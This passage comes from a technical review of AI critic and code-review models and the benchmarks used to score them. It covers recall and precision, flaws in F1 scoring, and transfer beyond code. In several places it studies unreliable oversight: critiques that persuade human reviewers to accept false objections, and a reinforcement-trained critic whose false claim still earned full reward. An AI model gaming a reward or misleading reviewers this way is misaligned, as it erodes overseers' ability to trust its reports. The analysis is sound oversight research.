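Trębacz and colleagues balance catching errors against avoiding false alarms differently in training and in code review. When they check code automatically while training a code-writing model, they prefer to catch as many errors as possible and can tolerate false alarms. The checker used in training can also have extra information about the task, while a reviewer of real projects often has to guess what the developer intended. The researchers therefore train the reviewer separately and warn that a single verifier for both jobs could fail at both.

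Precision also suffers because bugs are rare in real projects, as with the bug detectors described earlier. OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark*, the 2025 announcement of an agent that looks for security vulnerabilities, estimates that around 1.2% of code changes introduce bugs. At that rate, a reviewer that caught 92% of the bad changes would be right in at least half of its warnings only if it flagged no more than about 1.1% of the sound changes. Aardvark found 92% of the vulnerabilities in a set of test repositories, but OpenAI gives no precision for that test. The 92% also combines known and planted vulnerabilities, so it doesn't show whether Aardvark found one kind more reliably than the other.

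Aardvark tries to trigger each suspected vulnerability in an isolated environment before reporting it, a check CriticGPT could not run. OpenAI renamed Aardvark to Codex Security in March 2026. According to OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview*, false positive rates fell by more than 50% during the trial period, and findings with exaggerated severity fell by more than 90%. OpenAI does not give the starting rates, so it is unclear how many false alarms remain.

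GitHub's figures from late 2026 give a better idea of absolute performance. In a test on 219 proposed changes to open-source projects, reported by Help Net Security, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 together caught 66.2% of the critical bugs, while the best single-model setup caught 61.3%. In the service's Balanced mode, which had the highest precision, 75% of comments pointed to real issues. GitHub estimates that its cheapest mode catches 57% of issues at a median cost of $0.19 per review, and its most thorough mode catches 67% at $7.90. It tested the two modes on different sets of code, so the ten-point difference is only a rough measure of how much the extra computation helps.

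OpenAI's evidence from use is less direct. Programmers changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This rate is only a rough measure of precision, since a programmer may ignore a correct comment or act on a mistaken one. Trębacz (2025), in a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, said that experienced engineers struggled to assess comments on code they did not maintain. She had more than once dismissed a comment on her own code and found after an hour's work that it was right.

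Codex also writes many of the changes that the reviewer checks, using the same underlying model. Authors acted on 46% of the comments on changes written entirely by Codex, compared with 53% for changes written by people. Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer "similarly effective" on both. But in a separate test on known bugs, its recall was consistently higher on human-written code, and it fell faster on Codex's code when the reviewer was given less compute. This fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that stronger models' errors are harder to detect, although the bugs in the two kinds of code may also have differed in other ways.

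Trębacz and colleagues argue from the same test that checking code can take much less computation than writing it. The reviewer found a large share of the known serious bugs with a small fraction of the computation used to write the code. This seems to contradict the competition experiment, where one critique could not expose the faults in programs that had taken many attempts to produce. How the bugs were selected may explain the difference. The known bugs came from an earlier code-review model's comments, which people had confirmed, so a similar model had already found every one of them. The contest programs were not filtered this way, and McAleese and colleagues had looked for pairs that people found hard to tell apart. It remains unknown how much computation checking takes for bugs that neither an earlier reviewer nor a person has found.

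## CriticGPT on general assistant answers

McAleese and colleagues ran one experiment in which most of the answers CriticGPT read were not code. They describe it in a single paragraph under the heading "LLM critics generalize beyond code". The experiment is OpenAI's most direct evidence on whether a critic trained on code can find flaws in other subjects, and it is the source of the widely repeated 24% figure.

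### Rereading the "flawless" answers

While OpenAI was collecting data to train ChatGPT, people rated the model's answers. McAleese and colleagues took a large subset of the answers that a first rater had called "flawless." They had the RL-only critic, the version without the search, write one critique of each. If the critique reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these reviews, the contractor said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate exercise, second raters read "flawless" answers without a critique and rated 6% of them similarly poorly.

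The 24% is a share of the answers that the critic flagged, not of all the "flawless" answers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s CriticGPT uses generative AI to spot errors in generative AI’s outputs* (2024) reported that CriticGPT had found errors "in 24% of those datasets", which would be true only if the critic had flagged every answer it reviewed.

The number of errors found depends on the flag rate f, the share of answers in which the critic reports a problem. For 1,000 answers,

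confirmed problems = 1,000 × f × 0.24.

A second reading of the same 1,000 answers without the critic would reveal 1,000 × 0.06 = 60 problems. The critic matches that number if it flags a quarter of the answers.

| Share flagged | Answers people review | Serious problems confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 24 |
| 25% | 250 | 60 |
| 50% | 500 | 120 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 240 |

McAleese and colleagues do not give the flag rate, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell which row is closest to what happened. They also do not give the number of answers, but their abstract mentions "hundreds of errors". If that means at least 200, contractors must have reviewed more than 800 flagged answers, and the standard error of the 24% is at most about 1.5 points, so the figure is unlikely to be an accident of a small sample. OpenAI has since published a flag rate for a different critic. Trębacz and colleagues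 report that their code reviewer comments on 36% of the changes Codex writes by itself.

Whatever the flag rate, a contractor had to review about four flagged answers to confirm one serious problem, while a second rater without critiques had to read about 17 answers to find one. This saves money for a company that pays people to clean up its training data, as long as the confirmed problems are real.

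The meaning of the confirmed problems also depends on the flag rate. At a rate of 10%, a second rater could have found all 24 of them without the critic. At 50%, a second rater working unaided would have missed at least 60 of the 120. In that case, either the critic exposed flaws that people tend to miss, or its critiques persuaded contractors to mark down sound answers.

### Whether the critiques swayed the reviewers

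The contractors behind the 24% figure read only the "flawless" answers that the critic had flagged, and they saw its critiques, while the second raters behind the 6% figure read "flawless" answers in general, without critiques. A third group, reading the flagged answers without the critiques, would have separated the two effects. If, hypothetically, that group had rated 15% of the answers poorly, the critic's choice of answers would account for the rise from 6% to 15%, and its critiques for the rise from 15% to 24%.

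Even then, the second rise would mix useful information with undue influence. Undue influence alone could produce the whole result. If the critic had flagged answers at random, only 6 of every 100 flagged answers would have deserved a low rating. To reach 24%, contractors would have had to accept false objections to 18 of the other 94, or about one in five.

That rate is high but not absurd, judging by the closest later test on real assistant answers. No one seems to have published a direct replication of OpenAI's experiment. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), which reports that later test, studied 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini gave to its users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence, and the researchers treated the majority label as the truth when checking reviewers for mistakes.

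The AI checker was a Gemini 1.5 Pro model fine-tuned on human-written fact-checks. It splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, quotes evidence, explains its reasoning and gives a verdict. The final verdict is a majority vote over up to 50 attempts, and the share of attempts that agree measures confidence. The checker judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for online workers without help.

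Jain and colleagues then showed different groups of workers different parts of the checker's output. They compared the groups on the 280 sentences the checker was least confident about, where it was right only 60.5% of the time. When the checker was right, workers who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time, compared with 71% for workers without help. When the checker was wrong, the same help made workers significantly less accurate, lowering their accuracy from about 61% to about 45%, judging by the reported averages. A cash bonus for accuracy did not remove the effect. Workers who saw only the search results and quoted evidence did better than unaided workers when the checker was right, and no worse when it was wrong.

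CriticGPT's critiques state what is wrong without citing sources, so they resemble the reasoning and verdict more than the evidence. Some of the problems in the 24% are therefore probably false confirmations. It is hard to guess how many from this comparison, because the 280 sentences were unusually hard for the checker and the workers came from an online pool not selected for fact-checking skill. However, practice might not have protected OpenAI's contractors. In a later round, after the workers had become much better at the task, seeing the checker's full output made them less accurate on the same 280 sentences than unaided workers.

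Other evidence suggests that most reviewers resist false objections. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) gave raters machine translations with error marks already in place, some of them fake. On average, the raters removed most of the fake marks, but a minority frequently left them in. In OpenAI's earlier work on summaries, people who saw model critiques submitted valid criticisms about as often as people who worked alone. The influence of false objections on reviewers probably inflates the 24% without explaining all of it.

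### Unconfirmed flags and unread answers

Contractors did not confirm a serious problem in the other 76% of flagged answers, but some of those critiques may have described real, minor flaws that barely affected the rating. McAleese and colleagues do not separate these from nitpicks and hallucinated problems. The 24% is best read as the critic's precision on serious problems, counted per answer. Its precision on flaws of any size would be higher.

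Contractors may also have dismissed some correct critiques. They had no reference description of a flaw to check against, and lacking one made judgments noticeably less consistent on code. Code was chosen for the project partly because its errors are comparatively clear-cut, so agreement on open-ended answers may well be worse.

The experiment gives no estimate of recall, because contractors reviewed only the answers the critic had flagged. *Counsel* (2026), a dataset of human judgments on AI critiques of agent runs, has the same limit by design. Its annotators check only the passages AI judges have flagged, because searching everything else for missed errors would be much more work. But reviewing a sample of the unflagged answers would be enough for a rough estimate. Suppose the critic flags 250 of 1,000 answers and people confirm 60 problems. If they then read 100 of the other 750 answers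 and find serious problems in four, there are about 30 among all the unflagged answers, and recall is about 60 ÷ 90, or 67%.

There is reason to expect a lower figure for CriticGPT, because on code the RL-only critic was cautious and tended to omit kinds of error that were rare among the planted bugs. Most errors in general answers would be of such kinds. Invented quotations and wrong dates, for example, have no close counterpart among bugs planted in Python programs.

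Prompted models of the same period also had low recall outside code. *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (2024) tested how well 12 models with no critique training found errors in other models' answers. GPT-4 did reasonably well on answers to a task of writing math problems, but it missed most of the errors in two other tasks, one of which was fact checking. The stronger models had higher precision and lower recall. CriticGPT came from the GPT-4 family, so it would have approved many flawed answers unless its training on code corrected the low recall.

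### Transfer from code, or skill that ChatGPT already had

McAleese and colleagues make a reasonable case that their critic was useful beyond code. This test was harder and more realistic than the one on natural bugs, because the answers came from OpenAI's training data and the errors were natural ones that a paid rater had overlooked. The critic also had no search and only one attempt at each answer, but it still led people to hundreds of problems.

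The reward model helped here too. When the researchers prioritized answers whose critiques it scored highly, contractors were more likely to find a problem and the critiques contained fewer hallucinations. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) found a similar pattern when language models searched existing datasets for wrong labels. The more confident the models were that a label was wrong, the more often they were right. A team with a limited budget can therefore start with the highest-scoring critiques and stop when they lead to too few real problems.

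It is less clear that the reward model had learned this from code. It had also trained on ratings of ordinary ChatGPT answers and may have learned from those what people object to in general answers. McAleese and colleagues give no figures for the improvement from ranking and do not compare this reward model with one trained only on ChatGPT data.

The mixture of subjects is another problem. Most of the "flawless" answers were not code, but some were, and there is no breakdown of the results by subject. Suppose 40% of the flagged answers were code and contractors confirmed serious problems in 45% of those. The overall rate would be 24% even if they confirmed problems in only 10% of the rest:

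0.4 × 45% + 0.6 × 10% = 24%.

Code could also make up a larger share of the flagged answers than of the whole sample, if the critic reported problems in code more readily. Without separate results for each subject, readers can't tell how well the critic did on subjects such as medical advice or history, or whether its success outside code was mostly in related subjects such as mathematics.

The researchers did not report the same test with ChatGPT as the critic, so the result does not show whether training on code critiques helped outside code. ChatGPT was a strong critic of code even without critique training, and it had been trained on general assistant data, so it might have found many of the same problems in the "flawless" answers. If ChatGPT had flagged answers at the same rate and 24% of its flags had led to confirmed problems, as CriticGPT's did, the critique training would have added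 nothing outside code. If only 12% had, the training would have doubled the number of confirmed problems.

The experiment therefore supports its heading only in the sense that a critic trained mostly on code can draw people's attention to errors in a mostly non-code collection. How much of that ability came from the training on code is unknown.

### Collecting critiques of general answers directly

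Developers who want a critic for general answers can avoid the question of transfer by collecting critiques of general answers. *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025) did this at NVIDIA with more than 7,000 annotators. For each answer, three to five people wrote 50 to 250 words on how helpful it was and why. The researchers kept the three pieces of feedback that agreed most and discarded cases in which even those three differed too much. The training set covers 81,642 answers, of which 46% are general, 23% code, 20% multilingual and 12% science and mathematics.

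Wang and colleagues trained one model to write such feedback and another to revise answers in response to it. Using several drafts, pieces of feedback and revisions per question, their system scored 92.7 on Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. This was the best published score in March 2025. The score measures the quality of the final answers, not how many of the feedback model's criticisms were correct. It also does not measure transfer, because the feedback model had trained on every category.

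The same data would allow a much cleaner test than OpenAI's. NVIDIA released the feedback labeled by category, including critiques of 18,404 coding answers and 37,276 general ones. A researcher could train one critic on only the coding part and another on the general part, then compare both with the untrained model on held-out general answers. Comparing the code-trained critic with the untrained model would show how much carries over from code. The difference between the two trained critics would show how much is lost by training on code instead of general answers. The people judging the critiques should also see some false ones, so the researcher can estimate how often they accept a mistaken objection.

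## Critique-trained models on CriticBench and later benchmarks

OpenAI did not report how ChatGPT without critique training would have done on the "flawless" answers. With public benchmarks, anyone can make that comparison by giving the same answers to a trained critic and a general model. In 2024, the benchmark CriticBench tested two small trained critics in five domains, and both beat GPT-3.5. Because of how CriticBench scores critics, this result is much weaker evidence that critique training transfers than it appears.

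### Three benchmarks with one name

Three teams have used the name CriticBench. The first was Luo, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Critique Ability of Large Language Models*. Their benchmark contains 3,000 answers to grade-school mathematics problems, short programming tasks and questions that invite common misconceptions. They chose wrong answers that were likely to fool a critic, such as a model's most frequent wrong answer or the failing program that passed the most tests. In one example, a pack of four razors costs $4, with a second pack free and a $2 coupon. The wrong answer included the price of both packs, giving 75 cents per razor. The critic pointed out that the second pack is free, so each razor costs 25 cents. Critics had to write an analysis like this before their verdict, but Luo and colleagues scored only the verdict. They tested prompted models without critique training.

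*CriticBench* (Lin, Gou et al., 2024) contains 3,825 answers to questions from 15 existing datasets, which cover mathematics, commonsense questions, symbolic puzzles, code, and "algorithmic" tasks such as counting the objects in a list. Eight models wrote the answers. Simple rules and then GPT-4 checked them, and people settled the disagreements. For example, the reviewers marked one program wrong even though it passed its tests. It was supposed to keep the words with a prime number of letters in a sentence, but it recognized only the lengths 2, 3, 5 and 7, so it would drop an 11-letter word. The score is the F1 for identifying wrong answers, and it again depends only on the critic's verdict.

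*CriticEval* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the third benchmark, was also originally called CriticBench. It is the only one of the three that scores written critiques. Its nine tasks include translation, summarization, chat, mathematics and code. A model may have to criticize one answer, compare two, correct an answer, or judge another model's critique. GPT-4 grades written critiques from 1 to 10 by comparing them with a reference critique, which counts as an 8. Lan and colleagues found that these grades agreed closely with human judgments, and much less closely when GPT-4 had no reference. The grades may still favour critiques that resemble GPT-4's own, because GPT-4 drafted the references, which people then revised.

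### Auto-J and UltraCM

Lin and colleagues tested two trained critics, Auto-J and UltraCM, each with 13 billion parameters. *Training Language Models to Critique with Multi-Agent Feedback* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers made these critics by fine-tuning open models such as Llama-2-13B on critiques from GPT-4. Neither is therefore a supervised critic in the strict sense. Among the models on the benchmark, the chat version of Llama-2-13B is the closest thing to a same-base control.

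Lin and colleagues gave the general models three kinds of prompt. The first asked only for a verdict, the second asked for an analysis as well, and the third included worked examples. The F1 scores were:

| Model | Verdict only | With analysis | With examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B chat | 58.41 | 42.87 | 47.79 |
| GPT-3.5 | 69.94 | 51.44 | 59.88 |
| GPT-4 | 81.62 | 78.75 | 86.04 |
| UltraCM | – | 61.11 | – |
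| Auto-J | – | 65.29 | – |

The critics' lead over the much larger GPT-3.5, which Lin and colleagues take as proof that critique training is effective, depends on the prompt. Both critics beat GPT-3.5 when it had to write an analysis or was given worked examples, but GPT-3.5 beat both when it gave only a verdict. The gain over Llama-2 varies just as much. Auto-J is 22 points ahead of Llama-2-13B chat when the chat model writes an analysis but only 7 points ahead when it gives just a verdict, and UltraCM's lead shrinks from 18 points to less than 3. The 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model scored 60.47 when it gave only verdicts, almost as high as UltraCM.

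Llama-2 and GPT-3.5 appeared much worse at finding errors when asked to explain themselves, probably because the prompts changed how often they called an answer wrong rather than how well they could spot errors.

### Flagging every answer

Suppose a share p of the answers is wrong and a critic flags a share f of all answers at random. Its precision is p and its recall is f, so

F1 = 2pf/(p + f).

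On this benchmark, 51.63% of the answers are wrong. A critic that flips a coin for each answer has f = 0.5 and an F1 of 50.8, which is the baseline that Lin and colleagues use. But F1 keeps rising as the critic flags more. If it flags every answer, f = 1 and

F1 = (2 × 0.5163)/(1 + 0.5163) = 0.681, or 68.1.

Always answering "wrong" would therefore have scored higher than both trained critics. Of the 17 models on the benchmark, only GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 scored above 68.1, and GPT-3.5 did so with only one of its three prompts.

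The results for Vicuna-13B, a general chat model, show how strongly the flag rate affects F1. Vicuna flagged 22.04% of the answers when asked for a verdict only and 4.8% when asked for an analysis, and its F1 fell from 40.99 to 11.84. These figures imply that its precision was about the same in both cases (69% and 70%), so F1 fell because Vicuna flagged far fewer answers.

A score below 68.1 doesn't show that a critic has no skill, either. A cautious critic might read 1,000 answers, 516 of them wrong, and flag 300. If 270 of its flags are right, its precision is 90%, its recall is 52%, and its F1 is 66.2. Most people would find this critic far more useful than the program that flags everything, but it would rank lower on the benchmark. Scoring wrong and right answers separately makes the difference clear, since the cautious critic flags 52% of the wrong answers and 6% of the right ones, while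 the program flags 100% of both. Pandit and colleagues solve the same problem by scoring correct and incorrect steps separately.

The F1 scores of Auto-J and UltraCM could therefore reflect real skill, a habit of finding fault, or some of each. Telling these apart would require knowing how often each critic and its base model flagged right answers and how often they flagged wrong ones. The result gives very little support to the claim that critique training transfers, though it does not refute it.

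### Scores by domain

The domains differ greatly in how many answers are wrong, which makes their F1 scores hard to compare. Lan and colleagues reran Auto-J and UltraCM on the benchmark while testing MultiCritique, their own 7-billion-parameter critic. Their overall scores for the two older critics differ from the original scores by about two points, one higher and one lower, so the details of the test affect the scores slightly. The table gives their results by domain, along with the score from flagging every answer as wrong and the score of Llama-3-8B, a general model without special critique training.

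| Domain | Wrong answers | Flag everything | UltraCM | Auto-J | Llama-3-8B | MultiCritique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 66% | 79.9 | 76.5 | 80.0 | 78.3 | 89.4 |
| Code | 63% | 77.2 | 54.7 | 75.6 | 76.4 | 79.3 |
| Commonsense | 44% | 61.1 | 35.6 | 50.6 | 62.6 | 60.6 |
| Symbolic | 35% | 51.3 | 50.5 | 53.1 | 62.1 | 61.5 |
| Algorithmic | 34% | 50.8 | 25.2 | 52.1 | 62.2 | 57.8 |
| Overall | 52% | 68.1 | 59.4 | 67.4 | 70.7 | 75.7 |

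Auto-J's score falls from 80 in mathematics to 52 on algorithmic tasks. This drop does not by itself show a failure to transfer, because the score for flagging every answer as wrong falls by the same amount, since far fewer of the algorithmic answers are wrong. Auto-J's scores follow much the same pattern as those of a critic that objects to most answers. They stay within two points of the score for flagging everything in every domain except commonsense, where Auto-J is about ten points below.

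UltraCM scores lower than flagging every answer would in all five domains. On code, commonsense and algorithmic tasks, it also scores lower than flagging answers by coin flip. Unless its flags on those tasks were less accurate than random ones, it must have missed more than half of the wrong answers. It flagged a much larger share of answers in mathematics than in algorithmic tasks, so a critic's flag rate can change with the domain even if its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones does not.

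Lin and colleagues conclude that models are worse at criticizing tasks that demand attention to detail, such as repeating a phrase four times and dropping certain words on the odd repetitions. The general models averaged an F1 of only 26.8 on algorithmic tasks, compared with 48.3 in mathematics. But a critic that flipped coins would show about three-quarters of that gap, and models that rarely object score even lower.

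### MultiCritique

MultiCritique scored 75.66, well above what a critic could get by marking every answer wrong, so it must have some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Lan and colleagues present it as approaching GPT-4, which scored 78.75. That was the lowest of GPT-4's three scores, and it scored 86.04 when given worked examples.

The training critiques came from four models: GPT-4, Claude-1-instant, Qwen-1.5-72B and InternLM2-20B. Each model listed the flaws in an answer and gave the location, severity and a suggested correction for each. To help them, GPT-4 first wrote a description of the task, a list of criteria and, except in mathematics and code, a reference answer. GPT-4 then checked every reported flaw, discarded or revised the bad ones, and merged the rest into one critique. This produced 32,100 critiques at an average cost of $0.29 each, compared with the team's estimate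 of $8 for a human critique.

After training the critic to imitate these critiques, the team used reinforcement learning. They paired better critiques with worse ones, based on GPT-4's assessment of the flaws each one listed. Four small models then revised the answer eight times with each critique, and a reward model scored the revisions. The team kept a pair only if the critique rated better also led to better revisions. They trained a second reward model on the remaining pairs and used it to guide the critic's training. This method resembles CriticGPT's, except that no person rated the critiques.

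The team started from InternLM2-7B, which scored 24.71 on the benchmark and serves as a proper same-base control. Training raised the score by 51 points. But the base model scored far below the coin flip, so it must have approved most of the wrong answers. It could have gained 43 points with no more skill by flagging every answer as wrong. The 51-point gain is therefore a poor measure of how much better the critic became at finding errors. The remaining eight points don't measure this either, since F1 can't be divided up that way.

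The comparison with Llama-3-8B is more informative about transfer. MultiCritique is ahead by 11 points in mathematics and 3 in code, but slightly behind on commonsense and symbolic questions and 4 points behind on algorithmic tasks. Apart from a catch-all category, mathematics and code were the two largest groups in its training data. This is weak evidence that critique training helps most with the kinds of tasks it covers, because the two models have different bases.

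Commonsense questions may also be hard because they often depend on facts, and a critic can't correct a false answer if it has learned the same falsehood. Luo and colleagues suggested this explanation after finding that models of every size did no better than guessing when they judged their own answers to questions about misconceptions. In mathematics, where errors are usually slips in reasoning or calculation, larger models judged their own answers better than smaller ones did. GPT-4 had a similar gap on the later benchmark, where its F1 was 92.6 in mathematics but 71.6 on commonsense questions. If missing knowledge is the problem, training on critiques of other subjects is unlikely to fix it.

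### What the ablations credit

Lan and colleagues removed parts of their method one at a time to see which ones mattered. They ran these ablations on CriticEval, so the results explain the quality of the written critiques better than they explain the 75.66 score.

The filter on the preference pairs mattered most. Reinforcement learning raised the grade for written critiques from 5.71 to 6.07 with the filter, but lowered it to 4.84 without the filter. GPT-4's preference labels were apparently too noisy to train on by themselves. The background information also helped. Without the task description, criteria and reference answer, the grade after imitation training was 5.12 instead of 5.71.

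In a separate comparison, a critic trained on merged critiques from four models received a grade of 5.17, only slightly higher than the 5.07 for a critic trained on GPT-4's critiques alone. The merged critiques helped more with correcting mathematics and code.

Reinforcement learning barely improved MultiCritique's verdicts, adding only half a point to its CriticBench score. Almost all of that score therefore comes from imitation training.

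### Written critiques rank the training data differently

The most informative experiment in the MultiCritique paper compares training datasets on the same base model. Lan and colleagues trained separate copies of InternLM2-7B on Auto-J's 4,400 critiques, the 257,000 critiques in UltraFeedback (the dataset used to train UltraCM), and their own data.

| Training data | CriticBench verdicts (F1) | CriticEval quality scores (correlation × 100) | CriticEval written critiques (1–10) |
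|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 24.7 | 38.8 | 3.73 |
| Auto-J | 67.8 | 45.4 | 3.56 |
| UltraFeedback | 58.7 | 53.0 | 4.42 |
| MultiCritique, imitation only | 75.2 | 58.2 | 5.71 |

The middle column measures how well the model's scores for answers agree with human scores. Training on Auto-J's data raised the F1 by 43 points but made the written critiques slightly worse. Training on UltraFeedback produced better quality scores and written critiques than Auto-J's data, although its F1 on CriticBench was nine points lower. Someone choosing between the two datasets by F1 alone would pick Auto-J's, the worse choice for a critic meant to explain errors to people.

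The F1 scores also vary much more with the training data than with the base model. InternLM2-7B scored 67.8 when trained on Auto-J's data, and Auto-J, with nearly twice as many parameters, scored 67.4. When trained on UltraFeedback's data, InternLM2-7B scored 58.7, compared with 59.4 for UltraCM. One explanation is that a critic learns from its training critiques how often to object, and that this rate largely determines its F1.

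These results are better evidence that critique training can carry over to another test. With the base model held constant, training on two of the three datasets improved the written critiques on CriticEval. It is less clear how far the training carried over, because the datasets covered many kinds of task (123 in MultiCritique) and the test questions, though new, often involved the same kinds. GPT-4 also wrote or edited the training critiques, helped write the references and graded the results, so some of the gain may come from learning its style.

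The trained critics were still mediocre by the standards of the time. Auto-J's written critiques were graded 4.21 and UltraCM's 4.12, while Llama-3-8B, which had no critique training, scored 5.04. MultiCritique's 6.07 beat GPT-3.5's 5.06, but GPT-4 scored 7.90 and Qwen2-72B, a general open model, scored 7.83. A stronger base model raised grades more than any of these training sets did. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier.

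### Expert-annotated errors

FindTheFlaws (Recchia et al., 2025) tests more directly whether a model can say what is wrong. Three of its five datasets of long solutions contain planted errors. GPT-4 planted the errors in the mathematics and science set, and people reviewed them. For the graduate-level science set, experts rewrote most of the flawed solutions to deceive non-experts. For the programming set, GPT-4 added bugs to working programs. The medical set contains natural errors from GPT-4's answers to exam questions. The last dataset, CELS, contains arguments about contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban, and experts marked each sentence as sound or flawed.

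Recchia and colleagues first recorded whether a model's verdict was right. For flawed solutions, they then used a Claude model to check whether the error described was the one the experts had identified. On the graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same F1 for verdicts (0.69 and 0.70), but GPT-4o identified the actual error in only 41% of the flawed solutions, compared with 65% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Luo and colleagues had scored only verdicts, on the grounds that sound reasoning and correct conclusions usually go together. These results show that this assumption is risky, even for models much stronger than the ones they tested.

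In one part of the programming set, models had to find the fault in arguments that had the right verdict on whether a program was sound or buggy but faulty reasoning. The best model, o3-mini, described the same problem as the expert annotator in 24% of cases. A second human annotator did so in only 26%, so some of the difficulty must come from arguments with several defensible objections.

Experts no longer had a general advantage over the models. On the medical questions, o3-mini identified the error in 66% of the flawed answers, compared with 34% for a single clinician, though a panel of clinicians might have done better. Programmers were slightly better than o3-mini at judging whether programs were correct (F1 of 0.98 versus 0.97) and much better than the other models.

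Lojban was the one subject in which experts clearly beat every model at both tasks. Each question gave two sentences, only one of them grammatical, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written arguments for both choices. The expert who provided the human baseline had an F1 of 0.92 on the individual sentences and gave the same explanation as the annotators for 87% of the flaws. Few people write in Lojban, so the models' training data probably contained little of it. The five models were GPT-4o, o3-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, all released by early 2025, and newer models may have closed the gap.

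None of the five models tested was a dedicated critic, so the results do not yet show whether critique training helps. The annotated solutions in FindTheFlaws would suit a comparison between a critic and a model with the same base but no critique training. Lojban would be especially useful because a base model that knows little of the language has less existing skill that could be mistaken for transfer.

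## Critics trained on code or mathematics and tested on other subjects

A computer can often check an answer in programming or mathematics, so researchers can train critics in these subjects without asking people to write or rate critiques. They reward a critique if it leads to working code or a correct number. The resulting models are not supervised critics, but they are a useful comparison because their training signal is accurate and doesn't depend on human ratings. If their skill fails to transfer, noise in such ratings can't be the cause.

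### CTRL and working code

In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a critic called CTRL from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model for programming. The critic reads a contest problem and a program, then writes an analysis, suggestions and a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect". A second copy of Qwen2.5-Coder, which stays fixed during training, writes and revises the programs.

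Training had two stages. In the first, Xie and colleagues ran each program on its tests and gave Qwen2.5-Coder a hint based on the outcome, such as an input on which the program failed. The model wrote a critique with the help of the hint, and the critic learned to imitate that critique without seeing the hint. In the second stage, the critic wrote eight critiques of each program, and the answerer revised the program once for each. The reward R was 1 if the revised program passed every test and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization, compares each reward with the others in the group:

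advantage = (R − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation.

If two of the eight revisions pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The two successful critiques get an advantage of about +1.7 and the other six about −0.6. If all eight pass or all eight fail, the critic learns nothing from that program.

The control on code is the untrained Qwen2.5-Coder, the model CTRL was trained from. On CodeContests, the answerer solved 7.88% of the problems alone, 8.36% after one critique from the untrained model and 11.76% after one from CTRL. After five rounds of criticism, it solved 9.21% with the untrained critic and 16.24% with CTRL. Training also improved the critic's verdicts, almost entirely in the imitation stage, which raised the average F1 for recognizing passing and failing programs from 61.2 to 68.6. Reinforcement learning raised it only to 69.1. The critic trained by imitation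 alone helped the answerer no more than the untrained model did, so the improvement in advice came from reinforcement learning.

The reward doesn't require the advice to be accurate, however. In one published example, a program had to count the substrings of a string of zeros and ones that contain at most k zeros or at most k ones. It counted each group correctly but added the two totals, so it double-counted any substring in both groups. For the string "01" and k = 1, it would return 6 instead of 3. CTRL's critique mentioned the overlap but also included the false claim that the program missed some substrings. It then recommended checking all the substrings one by one with nested loops. A program rewritten that way would be slower but correct, so the critique could receive the full reward despite the false claim. This may be common. On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems,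 16.6% of the programs revised with CTRL's help ran out of time, compared with 10.5% of the originals.

CTRL's advantage also shrank when a different model wrote the programs. When Qwen2.5-Coder wrote them, one critique from CTRL produced an average success rate of 41.3% over three programming benchmarks, 1.8 points more than a critique from the untrained model. When GPT-4o wrote them, the difference was 0.7 points, and on LiveCodeBench the untrained critic did better, at 35.4% compared with 33.4%. Xie and colleagues take the GPT-4o results as evidence that a weak critic can help a stronger model, which is true on CodeContests. But the average gain from training was only a little over a third as large with GPT-4o, although the subject was still programming.

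Xie and colleagues tested CTRL on other subjects with JudgeBench, which has 350 pairs of GPT-4o answers to questions about general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. CTRL criticized each answer several times and chose the one it called correct more often. It chose the right answer in 64.3% of the pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The standard error is about 2.6 points, so this is clearly better than chance. The paired format avoids the main weakness of CriticBench's F1, because a critic that objects to everything would score only 50%.

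Xie and colleagues conclude that CTRL's judgment generalizes beyond code. They compare it with stronger models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it roughly matched overall and beat on the coding questions. This suggests that it trailed somewhat on the other subjects. Their discussion doesn't compare CTRL with the untrained Qwen2.5-Coder, so the 64.3% shows that the critic had usable judgment outside code after training, but not whether the training improved it.

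### Critique-RL and TheoremQA

In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to mathematics. When they rewarded a critic only for correct revisions, it became too cautious and left wrong answers alone. When they rewarded it more for repairing a wrong answer than for preserving a right one, it became too aggressive and led the answerer to abandon right answers. In both cases, the critic got better at judging one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worse at judging the other.

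Xi and colleagues addressed this by first training the critic to give correct verdicts. In the first stage, the critic earns a reward when its verdict on the original answer is right. In the second, it also earns a reward when the revised answer is right, while a penalty keeps it close to the first-stage model. Before both stages, the critic learned to imitate 6,000 critiques written by a small Qwen model, which Xi and colleagues had filtered by whether they led to correct revisions. The problems came from three mathematics datasets: GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH (competition problems) and AQuA (multiple-choice algebra).

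On MATH, a Qwen2.5-7B answerer was right 45.7% of the time alone, 51.8% with a critic trained only by imitation and 58.4% with Critique-RL. Xi and colleagues also tested transfer to two other datasets, where accuracy was on average 5.70 points higher than with no critic. It rose by 9.4 points on SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic word problems much like those in GSM8K. It rose by 2.0 points, from 19.4% to 21.4%, on TheoremQA, whose questions cover mathematics, physics, finance, electrical engineering and computer science.

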